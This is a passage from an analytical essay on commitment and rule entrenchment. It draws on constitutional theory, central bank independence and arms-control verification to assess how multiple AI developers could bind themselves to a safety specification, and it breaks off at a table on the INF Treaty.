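England after the revolution of 1688 is a well-known case. Parliament took control of the Crown's finances, and judges became independent. According to the economic historians Levinson cites, lenders then trusted the government more because it could no longer default at will, so it could borrow more and at lower interest rates. But the lenders were safe only as long as Parliament was willing to pay them, which depended on who sat in Parliament.

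Levinson collects several explanations of how such arrangements last. One is coordination. A party that loses an election would prefer a different result, but ignoring the vote risks civil war, and there is no other way of choosing a government that everyone would switch to at once. Another is repeated dealing. Parties that expect to take turns in power may tolerate an independent court because each will want its protection when the other side governs. This requires that they care enough about the future, can tell when someone has cheated, and do not expect their dealings to end.

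People also invest in the rules they live under. Parties organise themselves around an electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers who know how to win in court, so both lose something if the rules change. Some rules create their own supporters. A cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions gives firms permits they can sell, and the firms then lobby to keep the scheme. A carbon tax may be more efficient, but it creates fewer supporters.

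Levinson suggests that these forces tend to protect decision-making bodies more than individual decisions. He imagines a divided university faculty that lets a committee choose its new professors. Each faction dislikes some of the choices, but it expects to like others, and the alternative is to fight over every post. So a faction that would overturn a particular appointment may still defend the committee. He offers this only as a plausible explanation.

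A ban on releasing one valuable system is like a single appointment because the loser knows exactly what it has lost. Signatories would have more reason to defend a standing body that also shared accident reports, certified systems for sale, and settled many disputes, with each signatory winning some. Auditors who made a living from the tests would also defend it, but they might keep defending a test after it had stopped being useful.

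Levinson's account also complicates the distinction between violating a rule and amending it. He imagines that, after a series of terrorist attacks, a president orders detentions without legal authority, and most officials, judges and voters accept them. We could say that the president violated the constitution or that the country amended it without changing the text, but the choice makes little practical difference. If nearly everyone who could enforce a rule wants to be rid of it, a strict amendment procedure will not protect it, because they can break it with little opposition.

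The law professor Josh Chafetz replied that people obey constitutions not only out of interest but also because they believe they have a moral obligation to accept the community's decisions. Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, drew from Levinson nearly the opposite lesson, that society will not fall apart if we drop the idea of such an obligation. Levinson's mechanisms don't show that a rule deserves to last, since they protect the American tax break for mortgage interest as well as the right to vote.

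### A safety specification with several signatories

Suppose five AI developers agree not to release any system that fails a certain safety test. The agreement binds each developer against its own later temptation to release one. It also binds the five to one another, and it may bind people who never signed it. Each kind of binding needs a different justification, even though all three come from the same sentence.

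The precommitment argument applies most directly to each developer binding itself. If the pressure to release a failed system will be short, as in the weeks before a product launch, Waldron's compulsory delay may be enough. If the pressure will last, the developers can follow Kis and give the decision to somebody with less at stake. But suppose that after two years four of the five developers have honestly concluded, on good evidence, that the test fails harmless systems. They are then in the same position as the 1990 majority, and precommitment gives them no reason to keep the test.

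Each developer's leadership will also change. Jefferson's complaint applies less to developers than to nations, because a new chief executive can read the agreement and decline the job, whereas people born under a constitution had no such choice.

When the developers bind each other, they can justify the commitment as they would any contract, without a theory of impaired judgement. If one developer later changes its mind in good faith, it still owes the others what it promised, because they held back in reliance on that promise. Waldron's objection is therefore much weaker against an agreement between parties than against a people's agreement with itself.

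Each of the five developers has outside parties that can hold it to its commitment, which Elster's society lacks. The other four can watch it and retaliate if it breaks the deal. This protects the agreement against a temptation that reaches one developer at a time. If a huge new market tempts all five at once, no untempted developer is left to enforce the agreement.

If all five developers agree to drop the test, the contract gives them no reason to keep it, because the parties to a contract can release one another. None of them has wronged the others. They may have wronged the members of the public whom the test was protecting, but the public did not sign the contract. To stop the developers from cancelling it together, someone who represents the public has to be a party to it, with the power to refuse.

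The agreement might also bind outsiders. The five could persuade governments to make the test compulsory, which would constrain a sixth developer founded in 2030, as well as users who would have liked the systems that failed. Precommitment does not justify this, because other people would be restricting the sixth developer, which had not foreseen a temptation and asked for help resisting it.

That can still be legitimate, just as a law against dumping poison in a river is legitimate even though the factory owner never agreed to it. The law is justified because it prevents serious harm to others, so the test's legitimacy depends on whether it does the same. It also matters who made the rule and who can change it. Kis holds that people govern themselves only if they control their officials and the laws treat each of them as an equal, and that anyone without this standing is subject to the rule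 of others. A test written by five companies would not meet that condition. The same test would have a much better claim to people's obedience if a legislature adopted it after hearing from those it affects.

One might try to extend Holmes's argument to later generations, who can't decide anything for themselves if an AI catastrophe has killed them or taken away their power to govern. A rule that prevents such a catastrophe arguably protects their freedom to choose. But the argument covers only rules that prevent losses of that size, so it would not justify a permanent toxicity cap for new drugs, which people in 2060 may have good medical reasons to raise.

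Outsiders also have reason to be suspicious. Levinson notes that parties and interest groups often use commitments to entrench their own advantages. If the test costs £50 million to run, the five established developers may be able to afford it when the sixth cannot. The five could sincerely believe in the test and still benefit from its cost, so their willingness to bind themselves would be poor evidence that the test is worth imposing on others.

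## Central banks and the cost of a promise nobody believes

A legislature that gives an independent central bank control of interest rates binds itself in roughly the way AI developers would if they gave an outside tester control of their release decisions. Legislatures have done this often enough to provide decades of data on the results. Economists also have a precise explanation of why it might help, which doesn't assume that anyone is mad, impatient or selfish.

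### Why a well-meaning government can have too much freedom

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that wants exactly what its citizens want and knows the size and timing of its policies' effects. They proved that if this government has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose whatever looks best at the time, it will typically do worse than it could by following a suitable rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on the disagreement that worried Waldron.

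Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that houses there would be worth 3 to the families living in them, a flood would do 15 of damage, and levees to prevent it would cost taxpayers 10. If families knew the government would never build levees, they wouldn't risk 15 of damage for a benefit of 3, and the plain would stay empty. But once the houses are there, spending 10 to prevent 15 of damage is the right decision. Families can foresee this, so they build houses, the government builds the levees, and society ends up 7 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

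Strotz's spendthrift changes plans because the weights on future dates change, but the government in this example never changes its aims. Kydland and Prescott say that myopia is not the cause either, since the government weighs the whole future correctly each time it decides. But by the time it decides about levees, the families have already built, and it has no reason to consider how its decision affected theirs.

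The general version has two periods. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what people do in each period, *p*₂ the government's policy in the second, and *S* social welfare. When the second period arrives, the government takes *x*₁ as given, although *x*₁ depended on what people expected *p*₂ to be. Its calculation therefore leaves out this term:

(∂*x*₁/∂*p*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The first factor is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, and the bracketed term is the value to society of a change in that behaviour. Discretion gives the best result only if one of them is zero. Neither is zero on the flood plain, because people build houses there when they expect levees, and those houses make society poorer.

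An AI regulator could have the same problem. It announces that it will shut down any system that fails a safety test, but once hospitals depend on a system, shutting it down would hurt patients. A developer that foresees this will try to get its system into as many hospitals as possible before the test.

Patents show that an ordinary law can sometimes solve the problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government did so, people would soon invent less. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously recommend deciding this case by case. People instead ask how long a patent should last, which means comparing rules.

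### The value of being believed

Inflation was Kydland and Prescott's main example. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) developed it into the model that economists still teach. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and output rises. Even a central bank that cares only about the public's welfare might want this, because taxes and other distortions keep employment lower than citizens would like.

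In a common version, the bank tries to minimise the loss

*L* = ½π² + ½λ(*a*(π − πᵉ) − *k*)²

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The first term is the harm done by inflation. In the second, *k* is the extra output the bank would like, *a* is the output gained from each point of surprise inflation (it has nothing to do with the amendment cost *a* used earlier), and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Take *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and *k* = 4.

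| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise believed and kept** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Promise believed and broken** | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| **Discretion** | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Promise kept but not believed** | 2 | 0 | 9 |

If the bank promises zero inflation and people believe it, keeping the promise leaves output 4 short of the target. The loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4.

The bank does better by breaking the promise. While people still expect zero inflation, its best choice is inflation of 1.33. That creates a loss of 0.89 from inflation but cuts the shortfall in output to 2.67, which creates a loss of 1.78. The total loss is 2.67. Because the bank shares the public's aims, the public is better off too.

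People can do this calculation too. If they expect inflation of 1.33, the bank's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises to 1.93. Expectations settle only where the bank has no reason to exceed them. For a given πᵉ, the best choice satisfies π = λ*a*(*k* − *a*(π − πᵉ)), and setting π equal to πᵉ gives π = λ*ak*, or 2 here. Nobody is surprised, so output is still 4 short, which produces a loss of 4, and inflation adds another 2. The bank's freedom to choose has increased the total loss by 2 with no gain in output.

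The last row shows a sincere bank that nobody believes. Workers have negotiated wages for inflation of 2, so when the bank delivers zero, labour is too expensive and output falls by a further 2, bringing the shortfall to 6 and the loss to 9. A bank in this position will be tempted to deliver the inflation people expect, which confirms their expectation. A developer that holds back a dangerous system while its rivals assume it is bluffing has a similar problem, because it bears the losses from its restraint and they race anyway.

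Governments have another motive for surprise inflation: it reduces the real value of their debts. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the American public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. Lenders can foresee this too, so they charge higher interest rates.

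### Reputation without a law

A bank that sets interest rates year after year might keep its promise without any law, so that people continue to believe it. Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper shows when it would. Suppose that if the bank breaks its promise, people expect the discretionary rate of inflation in the next period and then trust it again. In the example above, cheating lowers the bank's loss by 1.33 now and raises it by 2 in the next period, from 4 to 6. If the bank multiplies next period's losses by δ, it keeps its promise as long as 2δ is at least 1.33, so δ must be at least two-thirds.

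Barro and Gordon's own version is less encouraging. They assume that the benefit of surprise inflation grows linearly with its size, so the temptation to cheat exactly equals the punishment before discounting. Any discounting then makes a promise of zero inflation unbelievable. The lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the discretionary rate, or about 5 per cent of that rate if δ is 0.9 and a third if δ is 0.5.

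In both versions, reputation is least reliable when the temptation to inflate is strongest. A war or a supply shock makes surprise inflation more valuable, so a promise that held in quiet years may fail. A finance minister who expects to lose office in the spring also has little reason to protect next year's credibility. Both problems are arguments for letting someone other than the minister set monetary policy.

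### Conservative bankers and costly overrides

The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that monetary policy be delegated to a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If society puts a weight of 0.5 on output and the banker puts a weight of 0.1, the banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, and everyone knows it. Discretionary inflation then falls from 2 to 0.4 without anyone having to make a promise.

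Rogoff stops short of recommending a banker who ignores output altogether, because economies suffer shocks. Suppose that each year, after wages are set, output unexpectedly rises or falls by 3, with equal probability. A banker who cares about output allows some extra inflation to soften the falls and also offsets the rises, while one who doesn't care lets every shock take full effect.

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
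|---|---|---|
| **0 (ignores output)** | 0 | 6.25 |
| **0.14** | 0.56 | 5.96 |
| **0.5 (same as society)** | 2 | 7.5 |

With these numbers, the best banker has a weight of about 0.14, and so allows a little too much inflation on average and responds a little too weakly to shocks. The balance depends on how tempting surprise inflation is. Eijffinger and Schaling showed in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (1995) that the best degree of independence is higher when surprise inflation brings greater benefits and when the natural rate of unemployment is higher.

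A conservative banker will still do badly in a catastrophe, so in 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government override or dismiss the banker, but only if it accepts a known penalty.

Suppose the government loses 3 if it overrides the banker with a weight of 0.14. In an ordinary bad year, with a setback of 3, the government would like more inflation than the banker allows, but overriding would gain it only about 1.9, so it leaves the banker alone. Now suppose output drops by 12 in a slump so rare that nobody allowed for it when setting wages. If the banker followed their own preference, inflation would be about 2, while the government would want 5.5 and would gain about 9 by overriding. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation to just over 3.5, which reduces the gain from overriding to no more than the loss of 3. The government gets much of the response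 it wanted without overriding the banker.

Overriding the banker should be neither too easy nor too hard. If it is too easy, the government will do it every year and people will expect inflation of 2 again. If it is too hard, the banker can ignore a depression. A real government probably couldn't strike this balance precisely, or persuade people that it would override the banker only in an emergency, but some countries have tried something similar. British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", for a limited time and with Parliament's approval. No government used the power in its first 25 years.

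In Lohmann's model, someone deliberately sets a penalty for amending a rule. The research director who raised the toxicity cap faced no penalty, while an unamendable rule can't be changed at all. Lohmann argues that a party facing shocks it can't describe in advance usually does best with a rule between these extremes, which it can amend if it accepts a penalty.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

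The best-known test is by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who scored central banks in 16 rich countries on independence and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, which fits the model's prediction that inflation doesn't raise output when people expect it.

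Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries over four decades. They scored each central bank law on 16 features, such as the governor's term and the limits on lending to the government. In rich countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no discernible difference, but the turnover of governors did. Argentina, the extreme case, replaced its governor almost once a year. A fixed legal term means little if each new government replaces the governor anyway.

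Adam Posen, an economist who later helped to set British interest rates, argued in the 1990s that these correlations were misleading. In his view, some countries have low inflation because powerful groups there, especially banks and other financial firms, oppose inflation, and these groups also demand an independent central bank. Once he accounted for the strength of this opposition, independence no longer predicted inflation. He also tested an implication of the theory. If people believe an independent bank, they should lower their wage demands as soon as it announces a campaign against inflation, and fewer people should lose their jobs. Posen found that job losses were no smaller in countries with independent central banks.

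Posen's objection is serious because nobody assigns central bank laws at random. Newer data help address part of it. Carolina Garriga compiled an index of legal central bank independence for 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) used it to study 118 developing countries and found that independence was associated with lower inflation, contrary to the 1992 result. By then many more developing countries had passed such laws, so there was more variation to study. Davide Romelli (2022), with an index for 154 countries, found that countries often reform their central banks because their neighbours have done so or because they are borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Those reforms owe less to domestic dislike of inflation, although a country that has to satisfy the IMF is probably making other changes too.

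The British case is useful because the change came as a surprise. In May 1997, days after winning an election, the government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The inflation expectations implied by long-term government bonds fell by roughly half a percentage point in the following weeks. Parliament did not pass the necessary law until the next year and could have repealed it at any time.

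Evidence on political pressure supports the same conclusion. The economist Thomas Drechsel gathered records of American presidents' contacts with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, between 1933 and 2016. He used President Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates to identify the effects of pressure, and estimated that such pressure raised prices strongly and for years without increasing output. Overall, independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, but the laws granting it probably explain less of the difference between Germany and Argentina than the early charts suggest.

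### The president and the Federal Reserve

The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the revolutionary Congress printed so much money to pay for its war that the currency became almost worthless, then decided to "tie its own hands" by chartering a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Two later national banks had similar protection. Congress let the first one's charter expire in 1811, regretted it, and chartered the second five years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second bank's charter in 1832, and the country then had no central bank for about 80 years.

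Congress created the Federal Reserve by ordinary statute in 1913. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a seat normally opens only every two years. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", a phrase the statute doesn't define.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump, who had publicly demanded lower interest rates, tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. No president had done this in the bank's 111 years. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denied them and sued. The following January, the administration opened a criminal investigation of the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, over his remarks to Congress about a building project (Newsmax, *Supreme Court Considers Trump's Bid to Fire Fed's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook and Powell called the accusations a pretext for gaining control of monetary policy.

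On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Cook could stay in office while the case continued. It ruled on the narrow ground that the president had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. But the majority also rejected the government's claims that courts cannot review the president's reasons and that any concern about a governor's integrity justifies removal. It said judges should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows unfitness for the job or is an excuse to install a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

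On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can fire officials at nearly every other independent agency without cause. The six-to-three decision overturned a 1935 precedent (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). The majority in Cook's case justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by citing the long history of independent central banking. An agency set up next year to enforce AI safety specifications would have no such history, so a "for cause" clause in its founding statute might not survive.

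The dispute continued in late 2026. In October, the president set up a committee to investigate Cook, relying on the Court's statement that he could try again with better procedure, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists the members as the president's chief economic adviser and two others he had appointed or chosen for senior posts. In November, Cook's lawyers refused to take part, arguing that the outcome was already decided.

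Trump has tried to escape the rule without repealing or openly defying it. He accepts that he needs cause and claims to have it. A party can escape many rules this way, by keeping the text but taking over deciding what it means. The majority warned that accepting the government's reading would turn for-cause protection into something close to at-will employment. The strength of the clause therefore depends on who interprets it, and at present that is a court on which one changed vote would have reversed the result.

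So far, the pressure has not visibly lowered interest rates. The bank's policy-making committee, which includes the governors and heads of the regional reserve banks, raised them in September 2026. Its chair was Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to replace Powell. The increase does not show how the governors would have voted if their jobs had not been threatened.

### Argentina's hard peg

Argentina tried a much stricter commitment. Prices there rose by more than 3,000 per cent in 1989 and more than 2,000 per cent in 1990, and few people believed the central bank's announcements. In April 1991 the Convertibility Law fixed the currency to the US dollar, at a rate that soon became one peso to the dollar, and required the central bank to hold enough reserves, mostly in dollars, to back all the money it issued. Economists call this a currency board, although Argentina's was looser than the textbook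 kind. The bank could no longer print money to finance the government or rescue the economy.

The peg worked quickly. Inflation fell to about 25 per cent in 1992, about 4 per cent in 1994 and nearly zero in 1996. The economy grew by around 8 per cent a year between 1991 and 1994. In 1995 a financial crisis that began in Mexico caused a bank run and a recession. The peg survived, which made it more believable.

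Acting on that belief, people took out mortgages and business loans in dollars while earning pesos, because the law made the two currencies interchangeable. These debts strengthened the peg, since devaluation would now bankrupt a large part of the country. The Convertibility Law was an ordinary statute that Congress could repeal by majority vote, but after a few years hardly any politician dared to suggest doing so.

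Then the dollar rose against other currencies and the peso rose with it, export prices fell, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued. Argentine goods became too expensive. A country with its own monetary policy would have cut interest rates and let its currency fall. Argentina could adjust only by pushing down wages and prices, which takes years and makes dollar debts harder to repay. The government was also running deficits and borrowing abroad, so it had no money to soften the recession.

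As doubts grew, the government made more promises. In August 2001 Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. On 1 December, as savers emptied their accounts, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, dozens of people died, and the president resigned. His successor defaulted on more than $80 billion of public debt, the largest government default up to then. Congress ended the peg in January 2002.

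By the middle of that year, a dollar cost almost four pesos. Output fell by about 11 per cent in 2002, to nearly a fifth below its 1998 peak. Unemployment passed 20 per cent, and more than half the population lived in poverty. The government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.4 to the dollar, so the people who had trusted the law lost the most.

The peg was only partly to blame. A government with smaller debts might have lasted longer, and Hong Kong has kept its currency board since 1983. But the dollar loans that protected the Argentine peg also made its end so destructive. Lohmann's override is meant for such a situation, and Argentina had no orderly way to leave. The IMF's own evaluators concluded in 2004 that the Fund had kept supporting the arrangement after it became unsustainable.

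### What carries over to a safety specification

Most independent central banks, including the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan, rest on ordinary statutes. The European Central Bank is a major exception, because changing its founding treaty requires every member state to agree. The German Bundesbank also rested on an ordinary statute, and for decades it had about the best reputation of any independent central bank, so credibility evidently doesn't require a rule that nobody can amend.

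Suppose the promise of zero inflation holds with probability *q*, because a later legislature might release the bank from it, and suppose people know *q*. With the earlier numbers, the expected loss is 12/(2 + *q*). This is 6 if the promise is worthless, 4 if it is certain, and about 4.14 if *q* is 0.9, so a promise that is 90 per cent reliable delivers 93 per cent of the benefit of a certain one. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) uses a richer model, in which the bank breaks its promise with a fixed probability, and also finds that fairly low credibility is enough to achieve most of the gains.

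Removing the last 10 per cent of doubt lowers the loss by only 0.14, and making the rule unamendable to achieve this would also remove the power to respond to a disaster. When output falls by 12, a bank held to zero inflation suffers a loss of 64, while a bank free to respond can limit the loss to about 43. A 1-in-150 chance of such a slump each year would be enough to cancel the gain, provided an amendable rule would have been changed in time.

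The statutes also had outside backing. German voters remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a politician who attacked the Bundesbank would have lost support. Bond traders watch the Federal Reserve, and a court has so far protected it. A new safety specification would start with much less of this backing. If Posen is right, the law may matter least, and a legislature that copied a central bank statute word for word for an AI regulator might get little of the effect.

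AI also differs from monetary policy in ways that weaken the comparison. A central bank makes the same decision about eight times a year, so the public soon learns whether to believe it, and the bank always has a reason to protect its reputation for the next meeting. The condition that δ be at least two-thirds comes from this repetition. A developer might face its greatest temptation to break a promise only once, over a system it expects to put it permanently ahead. It would then care very little whether rivals trusted it afterwards, so concern for its reputation would not hold it to the promise when the promise was needed.

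Inflation is also easy to measure. When the Argentine government began doctoring its price index in 2007, private economists collected prices themselves and published higher inflation figures. The government fined some of them, but it couldn't hide the prices in the shops. Nobody has an equivalent index for how dangerous an AI system is, and much of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

Finally, monetary mistakes are mostly reversible, though reversing them can be painful. The Federal Reserve let American inflation climb above 13 per cent by 1980 and then brought it below 4 per cent within three years, while unemployment reached nearly 11 per cent. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot get them back. The calculation that made 90 per cent reliability look almost as good as certainty depends on the assumption that a broken promise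 does limited harm. For a rule against an irreversible release, the remaining 10 per cent could be most of the risk. The damage from a specification that wrongly blocks a safe system is more ordinary, and people can stop it once they are able to change the rule.

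## Arms control and the fear that a rival will cheat

A central bank's promise is backed by courts and voters, but no higher authority can enforce an arms agreement between two hostile governments, and each suspects the other of planning to cheat. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that such agreements can still serve both sides. They based arms control on "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies". Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this was a bold claim because it placed the shared interest in military policy itself, where most people expected the conflict to be greatest.

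Suppose each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground. In a crisis, whoever strikes first escapes most of the retaliation, so even a government that wants peace may attack because it expects to be attacked. Both would be safer if neither side's missiles were vulnerable, and they can agree on this even if they hate each other. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, stressed that this common interest does not depend on trust. He thought ancient despots may have understood this better, since they exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

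His example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. He believed each side held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did so first. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after secret preparations, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever built. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Reciprocity had worked for almost three years, but secret preparation then gave the Soviet Union a lead of several months in atmospheric testing.

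### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B becomes a different game if racing alone risks an accident that would also hurt the racer, and that risk lowers the racer's payoff from 5 to 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each developer does best by doing what the other does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A holds back only if *p* is at least one-half. Two developers that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back.

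In the prisoner's dilemma, binding has to make racing unprofitable for both developers, because B would exploit A if A bound itself alone. In the assurance game, binding only has to make restraint believable. Once B sees that A cannot race, B's best reply is to restrain, and both get a payoff of 3.

Early warning helps too. Suppose A can detect B racing soon enough to limit the damage, so that A's payoff when it restrains and B races rises from 0 to 0.75. A will then restrain if it thinks B is at least 20 per cent likely to restrain.

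Neither side can see the other's payoffs. Jervis contrasts two theories of how wars start. In one, frightened states arm to protect themselves, alarm their neighbours, and end up in a war nobody wanted, as many people think happened in 1914. In the other, an aggressive state attacks because nobody deterred it, as in 1939. A government that mistakes an aggressor for a frightened neighbour will be exploited, and one that makes the opposite mistake will end up in a needless arms race. Negotiators can reduce the need to guess by designing agreements for the worse case, since inspections and penalties that deter a determined cheat should also reassure a frightened state.

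### How a treaty deters cheating

Because no court can collect a penalty, a treaty partner's main punishment for cheating is to stop restraining itself. As with a central bank's reputation, this can work if the parties face the same choice every year. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, and A needs *n* years to discover that B is cheating and respond. B gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 throughout. If B discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per year, cheating leaves it no better off as long as 0.9ⁿ is at least one-half. The threat therefore deters B only if A responds within six years.

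To guard against cheating, the parties to an arms control agreement need an observable limit, a good chance of detecting violations, time to respond, and a response the violator would want to avoid. Compliance verification, which means checking whether the parties keep the agreement, provides only the detection. A few treaties can do without it. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) limits these to agreements between parties that trust each other and agreements whose violations would be obvious or unimportant.

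Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are hard to observe. The treaty bans germ weapons but allows research on vaccines and other defences, which uses much of the same equipment, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Schelling thought enemies could keep to simple, all-or-nothing limits, such as no use of nuclear weapons, more easily than to a rule about which nuclear weapons are acceptable.

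Even a clear limit won't deter a state that expects to hide its violation. In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into its declared sites while it worked on a bomb at undeclared ones. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Others also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. A breakout is a party's sudden or secret departure from an agreement to gain a lead, and the response window is the time others have to respond before that lead becomes decisive. Schelling warned that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink, because 20 hidden bombs change little when two countries have 1,000 each but could win a war when both have disarmed completely. The response window can also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause in which the window shrinks as computing power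 grows.

Finally, somebody has to respond when a country breaks an agreement. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade, so no inspector was needed to detect the violation. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's, although Versailles had allowed Germany far less.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, argued that a violator might accept the risk of detection unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* how Iklé distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If victims only restore the balance, a violator gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing if it is caught. To deter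 cheating, victims have to leave the violator worse off, which means spending more on weapons themselves and risking a fiercer arms race.

States may not want to act when another state violates an arms control agreement. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. Sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complain that Washington avoids acting on violations in order to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

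### When inspectors see too much

Rivals could make cheating almost impossible to hide by letting inspectors look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and that a verified agreement could preserve the balance of power for less. They argue that rivals seldom allow such inspections because the openness that exposes cheating also makes an honest state easier to defeat. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

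In their model, state A monitors state B, which may arm in secret. In each period B can spend *k* on an effort that succeeds with probability λ, and A detects the effort with probability τ. Let *G* be B's gain from succeeding, compared with being punished, and let *S* be the largest reward A can offer B for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, A can find a reward that keeps B honest if

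[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B expects to lose, either because B completes the new weapons and A sees them or because A catches B first. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

If, for example, *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1, A has to detect cheating at least 22 per cent of the time. If B can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, the minimum rises to about 63 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which A would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the maximum is 50 per cent, the two states can make a deal when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2.

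The theory has been tested on three periods. Between 1990 and 2003, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it had another reason to fear inspections. The office that inspectors most needed to investigate also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that the inspectors' latest request could endanger the regime.

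Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so monitoring them would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know.

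Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

The archival evidence shows that governments worried about this trade-off, but it is less clear how often the trade-off decided the outcome. If the United States was set on removing Saddam, it might have invaded even if he had let inspectors into every palace. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964 but had caught up by 1972, so it had more reason to accept a freeze, with or without satellites. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also emphasises the superpowers' wish to protect their joint dominance from other countries. Coe and Vaynman report that their cases account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over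 two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the arms races and doesn't show what share of them the trade-off caused.

Inspecting an AI data centre raises the same difficulty, because the computers that could show whether a developer is keeping to a specification also contain its trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party has complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to find violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's conduct in Iraq shows why they might not.

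### The INF Treaty

| Treaty | In force | Notice required to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
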